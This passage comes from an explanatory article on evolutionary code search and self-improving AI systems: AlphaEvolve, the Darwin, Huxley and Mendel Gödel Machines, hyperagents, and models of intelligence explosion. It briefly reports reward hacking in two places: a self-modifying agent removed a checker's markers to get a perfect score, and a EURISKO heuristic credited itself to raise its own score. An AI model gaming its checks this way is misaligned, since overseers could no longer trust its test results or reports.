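| Effect of a better model | None | Better results |

A run of AlphaEvolve goes through these steps:

1. A person supplies a complete seed program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The seed can be very crude.
2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
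3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the person has provided, such as equations or research papers. Some of the instructions can evolve too, with the model suggesting new wording.
4. A language model proposes edits, each consisting of the exact lines to replace and the new lines. The first version used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for most of the proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
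5. The evaluator tests the edited program in stages, starting with small, easy tests. Only programs that do well go on to the expensive ones, which can take around 100 hours of computing for a single program.
6. The program goes into the database with its scores, and the cycle repeats.

The database has to keep varied programs as well as good ones, so it borrows from two older evolutionary methods. One keeps the best program of each kind, and the other divides the population into islands that evolve mostly separately. Novikov and colleagues found that using several scores often improved the results even when only one score mattered. They suggest that programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples, which resembles the argument for keeping specialists in lexicase selection.

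### One round on a small example

Suppose a program has to assign computing jobs to machines. Machine A has 6 processors and 2 gigabytes of memory free, and machine B has 4 processors and 6 gigabytes. For each job, the program gives every machine with enough room a score, and the job goes to the machine with the highest. The seed program prefers the machine with the most free processors:

```
return free.cpu
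```

The evaluator sends three jobs in order and counts how many find a place. The seed program places two. The prompt contains this program and its score, perhaps with an earlier attempt that used the first machine with room and also placed two. The model might then propose this edit:

```
- return free.cpu
+ return -abs(job.cpu / free.cpu - job.memory / free.memory)
```

The new line compares the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use with the share of its free memory, and prefers a machine on which the two are close. The evaluator runs it on the same jobs:

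| Job | Seed program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor, 2 GB | A | B |
| 4 processors, 1 GB | B | A |
| 1 processor, 3 GB | No room | B |

The seed program put the first job on A, which used all of A's memory and left five processors that no other job could use. The new program places all three jobs, so it enters the database with a higher score and will often serve as a parent.

Three jobs are far too few for a real test. A rule that always picked the machine with the most free memory would also place all three.

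Google used AlphaEvolve on a full-sized version of this problem in Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines across its data centres. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues give the rule that AlphaEvolve found. If a job would take a share *c* of a machine's free processors and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*). The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more otherwise. For the first job in the example, machine A scores −7.3 and machine B scores −2.7, so this rule also chooses B.

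The rule did better than the existing one on recent workloads not used in the search, and Google adopted it throughout its data centres. The rule can't put a job on a machine without room for it, because Borg excludes such machines before the rule ranks the rest.

### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the textbook method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

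AlphaEvolve reached this method indirectly. It started with a standard program that searches for multiplication methods by gradually adjusting numbers. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed how the program made these adjustments, added random noise and rewarded whole numbers and halves. The improved program then found the 48-step method. Novikov and colleagues report new records for 14 combinations of matrix sizes, including a drop from 93 multiplications to 90 for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 matrix.

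Google DeepMind described the 48-step method as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they fail when the entries are themselves matrices, so they cannot be applied level by level to larger matrices as Strassen's can.

The method is exact, so the result still stands, although others have built on it. In June 2025 Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a 48-step method that doesn't need complex numbers. Applied recursively, the 48-step method takes about *n*^2.79 multiplications for *n*×*n* matrices, compared with *n*^2.81 for Strassen's. Theory has moved much further for very large matrices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) describes the latest results. In October and November 2026, OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent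 is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. That exponent describes how the work grows for huge matrices, so it does not settle whether 48 is the minimum for 4×4.

AlphaEvolve's other mathematical results were mostly small improvements or ties. On more than 50 problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one of the same size, one more than the previous record.

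### Savings in Google's computers

Google measured the practical results itself. The first three rows below are from Novikov and colleagues, and the last is from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year.

| Software | What AlphaEvolve's version replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment of jobs to machines | The rule in use in Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |
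| A matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini | A rule written by experts | Routine 23% faster, total training time down 1% |
| FlashAttention, a routine in language models | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster |
| The database Spanner | Its earlier rules for reorganising stored data | 20% less write amplification |

Write amplification is the amount of data a database writes to storage for each unit it is asked to save. If Spanner wrote ten bytes for each byte saved, a 20% reduction would lower that to eight.

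As with BarraCUDA, speeding up one routine had a much smaller effect on the whole. If a 23% speedup cut Gemini's training time by 1%, the routine took up only about 5% of that time.

If AlphaEvolve found more improvements like this, each cutting the remaining training time by 1%, ten of them would reduce it to about 90% of the original. Halving it would take 69, since 0.99⁶⁹ is just under 0.5. They would have to come from many parts of the training process, because this routine alone can supply only a few. Gemini did help speed up its own training, but a single 1% cut does little to help find the next one.

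The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues write that tuning the routine used to take several months and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the earlier tuning time at weeks, not months. According to the 2026 review, AlphaEvolve took two days instead of months to find rules for what to keep in fast memory.

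Google has also used AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips (TPUs). In 2025 AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, though Novikov and colleagues note that tools used later in the design process found the same saving independently. In a May 2026 review, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs and reported that one of its circuits had gone into the chip. The review also gives customers' results, such as 10.4% more efficient routes for FM Logistic. Because the company selected its best results for the review, they don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails to help.

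### How much the evolution contributes

Novikov and colleagues tested how much evolution contributes to these results, which could come mainly from the language model. They removed parts of the system and measured how much worse it did on two problems, matrix multiplication and the packing of spheres. In the version without evolution, the model received the same seed program every time and could not build on its earlier successes. This version did worse on both problems, as did versions without background information in the prompt. On matrix multiplication, it also helped to use a stronger model alongside the small one and to evolve the whole file rather than only one function. The comparisons use averages of three runs on each problem, and the researchers were testing their own system.

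The evidence on stronger models is mixed. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, and Zhai and colleagues found that a model's strength had little effect as long as it followed instructions. The results may depend on the task, since FunSearch evolved a short function with almost no background information, so a stronger model had less information to use.

Comparisons with simpler methods at equal cost are more informative. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, chose nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and gave each method $20 to spend on language models. AlphaEvolve itself is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system from the company Sakana AI. They compared it with two much simpler methods:

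- **Independent sampling.** Ask the model for many programs separately and keep the best.
- **Sequential sampling.** Ask for a batch of programs, show the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, and ask for another batch. Good scores give a program no advantage until the end, when the best one wins.

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. The table shows four of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference. Higher values are better except in the last row.

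| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

The simple methods also finished in one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. But Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may explain some of the differences.

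On the sphere problem, none of the three methods came close to AlphaEvolve, which probably had a far larger budget and more expert advice. AlphaEvolve also let each new program start from the best arrangement found so far, so small gains could accumulate over a long run. A budget of twenty dollars may be too small for that to matter. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since evolution can help on long, expensive searches even if repeated sampling does about as well on short ones.

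How people set up the problem often mattered more than the search method. With ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt, which contains expert hints about packing circles, all three runs reached the best result its developers had reported. Without the hints, only one of three did. On the uncertainty inequality, every method had improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, the simple methods and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

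The choice of language model doesn't seem critical either, at least for packing circles. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system, which is also open, beat AlphaEvolve's published score on a packing problem with each of three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, without retuning.

A model asked repeatedly for changes may keep proposing much the same program. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) points out that this is hard to detect in an ordinary run, because selection can also make the population uniform. AlphaEvolve counters the problem by randomly varying the wording of its prompts and keeping diverse programs in its database.

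Search methods that need little compute can also do work that language models do poorly. Bosio and colleagues found that models are good at structuring a control program but bad at choosing its exact numbers, so they had a small model write the programs and a standard optimiser adjust the numbers. For a simulated four-legged robot, this raised the score from 62.1 to 181.3. Zhai and colleagues had the model mark pieces of code that could vary and list alternatives for each. Three pieces with three alternatives each give 27 programs from one request. An automatic search then finds the best combinations. Their system needed up to 100 times fewer requests than earlier methods.

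### Algorithms found by reasoning models

By late 2026, language models were also finding new algorithms without an evolutionary search. The best-known example concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Audio software and medical scanners use it. For *n* measurements, the standard method from 1965 takes about *n* log *n* steps, and many researchers thought no faster method was possible.

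On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that takes about *n* (log *n*)^(1 − ε) steps. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) gives ε as 10⁻¹³. For a million measurements, log *n* is about 20, and the formula implies a saving of one step in roughly three trillion. The standard method needs only about 20 million steps, so the saving is far less than one step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects no direct practical use, but he thinks the ideas behind such results could eventually have some.

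OpenAI released the Fourier algorithm with hundreds of other results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal frontier model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The Fourier algorithm may not be one of these, but the process Dent describes is very different from thousands of rounds of editing and scoring.

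A search like AlphaEvolve's could hardly have found this algorithm by timing programs or counting their steps, because the improvement is too small for any evaluator to measure. It is established only by a theorem about what happens as *n* grows without limit, and finding it required a proof.

A second result, on 24 November, went much further. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the minimum number of operations is about *n* times the square root of log *n* in the standard model, which counts only additions of weighted numbers. The new method uses a polynomial to predict almost all the outputs of a related transform, then corrects the few positions where the prediction is known to fail. OpenAI proved that this number of operations is enough and that no method can do substantially better, and the computer program Lean checked the proof. For a million measurements,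 the saving could be at most four- or fivefold. Real software would probably gain much less, because the model ignores the time spent moving data, which is most of the running time in practice.

The two approaches therefore suit different problems. A reasoning model can prove facts about every possible input, including that no better method exists. AlphaEvolve produces working code, with gains measured on the machines that will run it. The approaches can also be combined, since the model proposing edits in an evolutionary search can reason about them first.

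### What people still have to supply

Evolution driven by language models works only where an automatic evaluator can score the results. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. A language model can grade qualities such as simplicity, an option AlphaEvolve offers, but such grades are subjective. As in GP, the search can also exploit any gap between the score and what people want.

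A noisy evaluator can also mislead the search. Gideoni and colleagues tested systems that automatically design procedures for using a language model to solve mathematics competition problems. The researchers had scored each procedure only three times, and the apparent winners did worse when scored ten times. If 100 equally good procedures have somewhat random scores, the one with the highest score is just the luckiest. None of the selected procedures did as well as asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

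AlphaEvolve also starts from working code. All Google Cloud customers have been able to use it since July 2026. They provide a baseline algorithm and their goals, as Beyer (2026) explains in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* adds that the code should already function correctly. AlphaEvolve is therefore closer to genetic improvement than to Koza's runs from random programs, and it shares genetic improvement's difficulty with entirely new systems.

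Setting up the search can take more work than running it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often could not state what they wanted until they saw what the system did with their first attempt. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. Gideoni and colleagues cite that paper's finding that formulating a problem well or mentioning a relevant theorem could decide whether the search improved a bound or got stuck.

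In most of these systems, the language model, the evaluator and the rules of the search stay fixed while the program evolves. Gideoni and colleagues think further gains will probably come from changing those fixed parts, which people still design by hand.

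## Systems that rewrite their own code

The fixed parts of an evolutionary search are software too, so a computer can try to improve them as well. Such a system can work at three levels:

- **Program.** It improves code that does some other job, as ordinary GP and AlphaEvolve do.
- **Method.** It improves its own way of finding improvements, such as its mutation operators or the tools it uses to edit code.
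- **Model.** It improves the language model that proposes the changes, by retraining it or designing a better one.

A software singularity in the strong sense would need progress in the method or model used to find improvements, because that progress might help find the next improvement. A better sorting program does little to help with this. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time was barely progress of this kind, because it made the model faster to train but no better at proposing changes.

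### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began working at the method level in 1976. His earlier program AM, the Automated Mathematician, explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying a more general version of any concept that had few examples. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, however, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets worked poorly in number theory.

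Lenat wanted AM's successor, EURISKO, to adapt its heuristics as well. At first, mutating them almost always produced useless rules. Lenat (1983) explains that AM had benefited from a close match between mathematics and LISP, the language he wrote it in. A small edit to the LISP code for a mathematical idea often produced another sensible idea, but the same kind of edit ruined a heuristic. He therefore designed a language that divided each heuristic into dozens of slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Changing one slot usually left a meaningful rule.

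EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat supplied 146 concepts, and the program ran about 10,000 simulated battles over several weeks, adjusting its fleets and adding heuristics. Most human players built about 20 agile ships with light armour and expensive guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it easily won the American championship in 1981.

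The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week beforehand, but EURISKO won again. Lenat said a week would have been too short in the first year, so the heuristics from 1981 had apparently improved the method slightly by making the second search faster.

Lenat did much of the work himself. He left the program running overnight, then in the morning encouraged its best ideas and removed mistakes. Johnson quotes him as saying that the credit for the win should be "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko".

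EURISKO never gained much control over its own workings. Lenat had stored the code that decided what to do next in a form the program could change, but he writes that changing it "always resulted in bugs", because the program contained too little knowledge about programming and learning. A flaw in the scoring also let one useless heuristic keep raising its own score by finding the most valuable new concepts and listing itself as their creator. In 1984 Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project to give computers everyday knowledge by entering it by hand.

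### Evolving the way programs vary

In his 1987 thesis, Schmidhuber proposed evolving the evolutionary operators. Programs that carry out crossover and mutation would form a population of their own, and the system would score them by the programs they produced. A further population could improve those operators, and so on without end.

The number of tests rises steeply with each layer. If scoring one operator takes a full GP run of 300,000 tests, evolving operators on the same scale takes 300,000 runs, or 90 billion tests. One more layer would take about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ tests.

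Spector's autoconstructive evolution avoids separate layers by having each program contain the code that makes its children. The Push language suits this because a running program can treat code as data and build an altered copy of itself. Children inherit the code for reproduction, so families whose code produces useful variations should last longer.

As with Ni and Spector's evolving mutation rates, selection in autoconstructive systems tends to favour programs that hardly change their children. These systems therefore need some rule against exact copies. They also have to discover a good way of making changes, whereas an operator such as UMAD supplies one from the start.

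### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, would change itself only after proving that the change was useful. According to his overview *2006* (2007), it starts with a formal description of its hardware, its software, what it knows about its environment, and its goal. It then searches systematically through pairs of programs and proofs. When it finds a proof that a rewrite will help it achieve its goal, it makes the rewrite. This may replace any part of the machine, including the part that searches for proofs.

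*Goedel Machines* contains a theorem that every such rewrite is globally optimal, within the limits of what the machine can prove. The theorem is strong because the machine must prove that making the change now is better than continuing to look for another. In principle, the machine could therefore work at all three levels.

In practice, hardly any useful change to an AI system comes with such a proof. A proof is plausible when a rewrite replaces a sorting routine with a faster one that always gives the same output. But if a rewrite gives a programming agent a new tool for running tests, whether this helps depends on how a network with billions of parameters will use the tool and on what tasks people will give it. Nobody has axioms from which to derive either. Searching for a proof also takes time that the machine could have spent on its task.

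In the 1990s, Schmidhuber developed the success-story algorithm, which judged self-modifications by their results. At regular checkpoints, it undid any that had not been followed by a higher long-term rate of reward. Recent systems also judge changes by their results, but they use language models to write the changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a self-modifying agent (DGM) that tests its changes on programming tasks. It consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is ordinary code containing the model's instructions, its tools and the order of its steps. The agent can rewrite the scaffold, but the model stays the same. A run works as follows:

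1. **Archive.** Start an archive with one simple agent, whose editing tool can only show or overwrite whole files.
2. **Choice of parent.** Draw an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that have high scores and few working children.
3. **Diagnosis.** Show another language model the record of a task that the parent failed, and ask it for one general improvement to the scaffold.
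4. **Self-edit.** Have the parent write this improvement into a copy of its own code.
5. **Benchmark test.** Try the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. The best agents may take a longer test.
6. **Archiving.** Keep every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, and go back to step 2.

In step 2, the chance of choosing an agent with score *s* and *n* working children is proportional to

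1/(1 + e^(−10(*s* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children, its weight would be 0.1. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks and has no children gets about 0.05. If the archive held one of each, their chances of being chosen as a parent would be 77%, 15% and 7%. Weaker agents can still be chosen because they may lead to better ones later. In one run, two ancestors of the best agent scored below their parents.

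Zhang and colleagues used the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which has smaller tasks in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the score rose from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench. It rose from 14% to 38% on 50 Polyglot tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole of Polyglot. The latter figure is more reliable because the best agent had been chosen by its score on the 50 tasks.

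A programmer might have made the same changes. One change let the editing tool replace a chosen piece of text without rewriting the whole file. Another had the agent attempt a task several times and use a language model to pick the best attempt. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions without some of the parts:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
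|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row matters most here because it shows a version in which the agents improve but the starting agent still makes every edit. That version gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, which leaves 11 for improvement in how the agents are edited. A more direct sign of better editing is that 51.3% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the third-row version. But the full run cost more than twice as much as that version, and Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot.

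They then tested the finished scaffolds with other language models. On SWE-bench, replacing the original scaffold with the evolved one raised the score from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. On Polyglot, where the search had used o3-mini, the evolved scaffold raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one percentage point. The changes made in that search had probably made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

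The system sometimes gamed its own evaluation. In a side experiment meant to stop the model from inventing test results, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the checker looked for.

### Judging agents by their descendants

The DGM relies on the assumption that agents good at programming tasks are also good at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing the score of each agent in a finished run with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Noise may partly explain the weak correlation, since the scores came from a small number of tasks.

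The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses parents by the combined results of each agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests and its descendants pass 8 of 40, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 24 of 40. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) would favour A. The HGM would favour B, because B and its descendants have passed 28 of 50 tests, compared with 14 of 50 for A and its descendants. A version of this measure that left out the most closely related results had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later success.

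With the same number of tests, the HGM reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The saving in time is more convincing, as the HGM used 517 processor hours and the DGM used 1,231. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, the HGM raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

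*Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM; Liu, Liu et al., 2026) improves the evidence an agent receives before it edits itself. The earlier systems show the agent one failed attempt at a task. The MGM can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, which helps distinguish a recurring weakness from a single mistake. It can also show how an agent from another branch of the family tree handled the same task. This second comparison resembles crossover, except that the agent writes its own version of the other agent's technique instead of copying its code.

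With the same starting agent and number of tests, the MGM raised the score on a set of Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the HGM raised it to 77.9%. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the MGM raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the HGM raised it to 73.3%. Liu and colleagues were able to do only a few repeated runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

They also tested the agents that had evolved on Polyglot on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The starting agent solved 16.7% of the tasks and the MGM's agent solved 26.7%, but the HGM's agent solved only 13.3%. An agent that rewrites itself to do much better on one benchmark can therefore become worse on another.

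### Making the improver editable

The DGM looks for improvements by following instructions that people wrote and that it cannot change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made these instructions editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that proposes changes to the whole program, including itself.

Researchers tested hyperagents on tasks where skill at the task would not help with editing code, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The original Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) scored 0% on this task in a typical run, and hyperagents reached 71%. But the DGM reached 59% after people rewrote its instructions for the task, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant, so hyperagents had mainly saved people the work of adapting the system.

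A second experiment directly measured how well hyperagents make improvements. Zhang and colleagues used hyperagents from earlier runs on other tasks to produce a program that grades solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The part of each hyperagent that proposes changes had 50 attempts and could not itself change during the test. The table shows the median gain in grading accuracy over five runs.

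| What came from earlier runs | Gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the part that does the task | 10 points |
| Only the part that proposes changes | 62 points |
| Both parts | 63 points |

This is good evidence that the method improved, since almost all the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. In the earlier runs, hyperagents had added a record of past scores and notes on what had worked, which are useful for any task. The 62-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because the starting program scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, and some of the gain came from correcting that.

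Other systems change parts that even hyperagents keep fixed. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve together with the agents, so the search can work on tasks such as writing papers, where no fixed benchmark can score the result. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the agents decide which changes to keep by inspecting the new code instead of using benchmark scores.

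*SIA* (2026) comes closest to the model level. Once changes to the scaffold stop helping, it also adjusts the weights of the language model that does the task. But it would improve itself at the model level only if the retrained model also proposed the next changes. *Recursa* (2026) is designed to improve its model, scaffold and stored knowledge, but so far it has improved only the knowledge.

| System | Highest level | What it can change |
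|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Program | Code that someone gives it |
| EURISKO | Method | Its heuristics |
| Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal | Method | The operators, and whatever improves them |
| Autoconstructive evolution | Method | How each program makes its children |
| Gödel machine | Model, in theory only | Everything |
| DGM, HGM and MGM | Method | The agent's scaffold |
| Hyperagents | Method | The scaffold and the way it looks for improvements |
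| *SIA* | Model, in part | The scaffold and the weights of the model that does the task |

### Where the gains level off

The language model limits what a scaffold can achieve. Better tools help a model use the abilities it has, but each later tool has less left to add. The published results show how much depends on the model:

| System | Model that took the tests | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
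| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o3-mini | 20.0% → 50.0% | 14.0% → 38.0% |
| HGM | GPT-5 mini; Qwen3-Coder-30B | 40.0% → 56.7% | 20.3% → 30.5% |
| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B | 68.3% → 78.3% | 50.8% → 93.2% |

(Where two models appear, the first took SWE-bench and the second took Polyglot.)

On both benchmarks, the MGM's starting agent scored higher than the best agent the DGM produced. The comparison is rough, because the sets of tasks and perhaps the starting agents differed. But most of the difference in scores probably came from a newer model, which people had trained. None of these three systems contributed to the models.

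A percentage score also has a ceiling. After reaching 93.2% on its Polyglot tasks, the MGM had only about four left to solve, so further improvement would hardly show. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a general form of this argument. If quality has a fixed maximum, future gains cannot add up to more than the remaining distance, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. For a fixed model, the maximum is the best result any scaffold could get from that model. The argument is sound, but it does not establish how high the maximum is or how soon a system would come close to it, and it does not apply to goals without a maximum.

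A system may stop improving well before it reaches such a limit. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that current self-improvement "consistently saturates" because models cannot reliably predict the later effects of changing their own structure, so they make shallow changes. Liu and colleagues add that a model specialised in programming may be worse at self-improvement than a weaker programmer that reasons better, because self-improvement requires working out why an attempt failed. More programming practice would not necessarily correct that.

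### What compounding gains would look like

A rising benchmark score does not show that a system's gains compound. In one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the starting agent made every edit, so the method of making edits never improved, but the score still rose.

A better experiment would save the part of an agent that proposes changes at several points in a run, for example after 0, 50, 100 and 150 self-edits. Experimenters would then measure how much each saved version spends to improve the same simple program to a given level, using the same language model and new tasks. If the costs were $800, $400, $200 and $100, every 50 self-edits would have halved the cost of improvement, and the gains would be compounding. If they were $800, $400, $350 and $340, the method would have improved once and then levelled off. The experiment should measure something with plenty of room to improve,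 such as a program's speed, and should also count the cost of the self-edits.

The closest existing result comes from *Hyperagents*, in which Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents on the grading task for 200 rounds while the agents kept changing their own method. Agents with experience from earlier runs improved faster at first and reached a median accuracy of 64%, compared with 61% for those that started afresh. That difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues write that their experiments do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

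## When self-improvement would accelerate itself

No self-modifying agent has yet clearly accelerated its own improvement, but I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity was bound to. Designing machines is one of those activities, so each machine could design a better one. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

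### The missing premise

Good's argument shows that each machine could design a better one, but not how long this would take. A better designer may also face a harder problem, because its predecessors have already made the easy improvements.

Suppose the first machine takes a year to design the second, and each machine works twice as fast as the one before. If each design takes three times as much work as the last, the second machine needs 18 months to design its successor and the third needs 27. If each design takes only 1.5 times as much work, the second machine needs nine months and the third just under seven. Good's intelligence explosion requires something like the second case, but his argument does not rule out the first.

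A 2018 post on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, argues that machine design may well have diminishing returns like those in chess, where each further gain in strength takes much more computing. But whether returns diminish depends partly on how progress is measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Intelligence has no such standard measure, so many economists instead model software efficiency, meaning how much software can do with a given amount of computing.

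### A model with one equation

Let y be the level of the software and β the strength of diminishing returns, after allowing for the help that better software gives to research. A simple model is

dy/dt = y^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which the software improves. Dividing both sides by y gives its growth rate, y^(−β). If β is positive, the growth rate falls as the software gets better. If β is negative, it rises. From a starting level y₀, the solution is

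y = (y₀^β + βt)^(1/β)

When β is exactly 0, this formula no longer works and the solution is ordinary exponential growth, y₀eᵗ. The table shows three cases that all start from y = 1.

| β | y at t = 1 | y at t = 1.9 | y at t = 2 | Time taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 400 | Infinite | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |

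With β at −0.5, better software speeds up research more than harder problems slow it down. Each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, so infinitely many of them fit into two units of time. With β at 0, the two effects cancel and the software keeps doubling at a steady pace. With β at 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. The software never stops improving, but by t = 10 it is only 36 times better than at the start, compared with 22,000 times when β is 0.

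The software improves itself in all three cases. Only the first is a software singularity in the strong sense.

### Why real progress would stop short of infinity

According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, probably no one in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Software can only become so efficient, because most tasks need some minimum number of operations. OpenAI's proof about the Fourier transform, for example, establishes such a minimum in the standard model.

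The limits could still be far off. If the best possible software were a million times better than today's, the first case could describe nearly all of the improvement, and the software would reach that limit at t = 1.998.

Self-improvement is also limited by the time it takes to make a new version of a system, which the paper calls the generation time, because each version has to exist before it can help build the next. Similarly, when a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart feed back, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume steps up about once every tenth of a second. The paper proves that if the generation time never falls below some minimum, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large each step is.

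Suppose one unit of time in the first case is a year and each doubling needs a new generation of software. The first doubling would take seven months, the second five, and the seventh less than four weeks. But if training and testing a new version takes at least a month, the software can double at most once a month, which still allows a 4,000-fold improvement each year. Growth could be faster if each generation brought more than a doubling, but it could not become infinite.

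### Forethought's case for an explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to estimate whether the feedback from better AI is stronger than diminishing returns. Like much recent work, theirs builds on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It has two parameters that matter here:

- λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number speeds up progress by 41%, because some of them duplicate one another's work.
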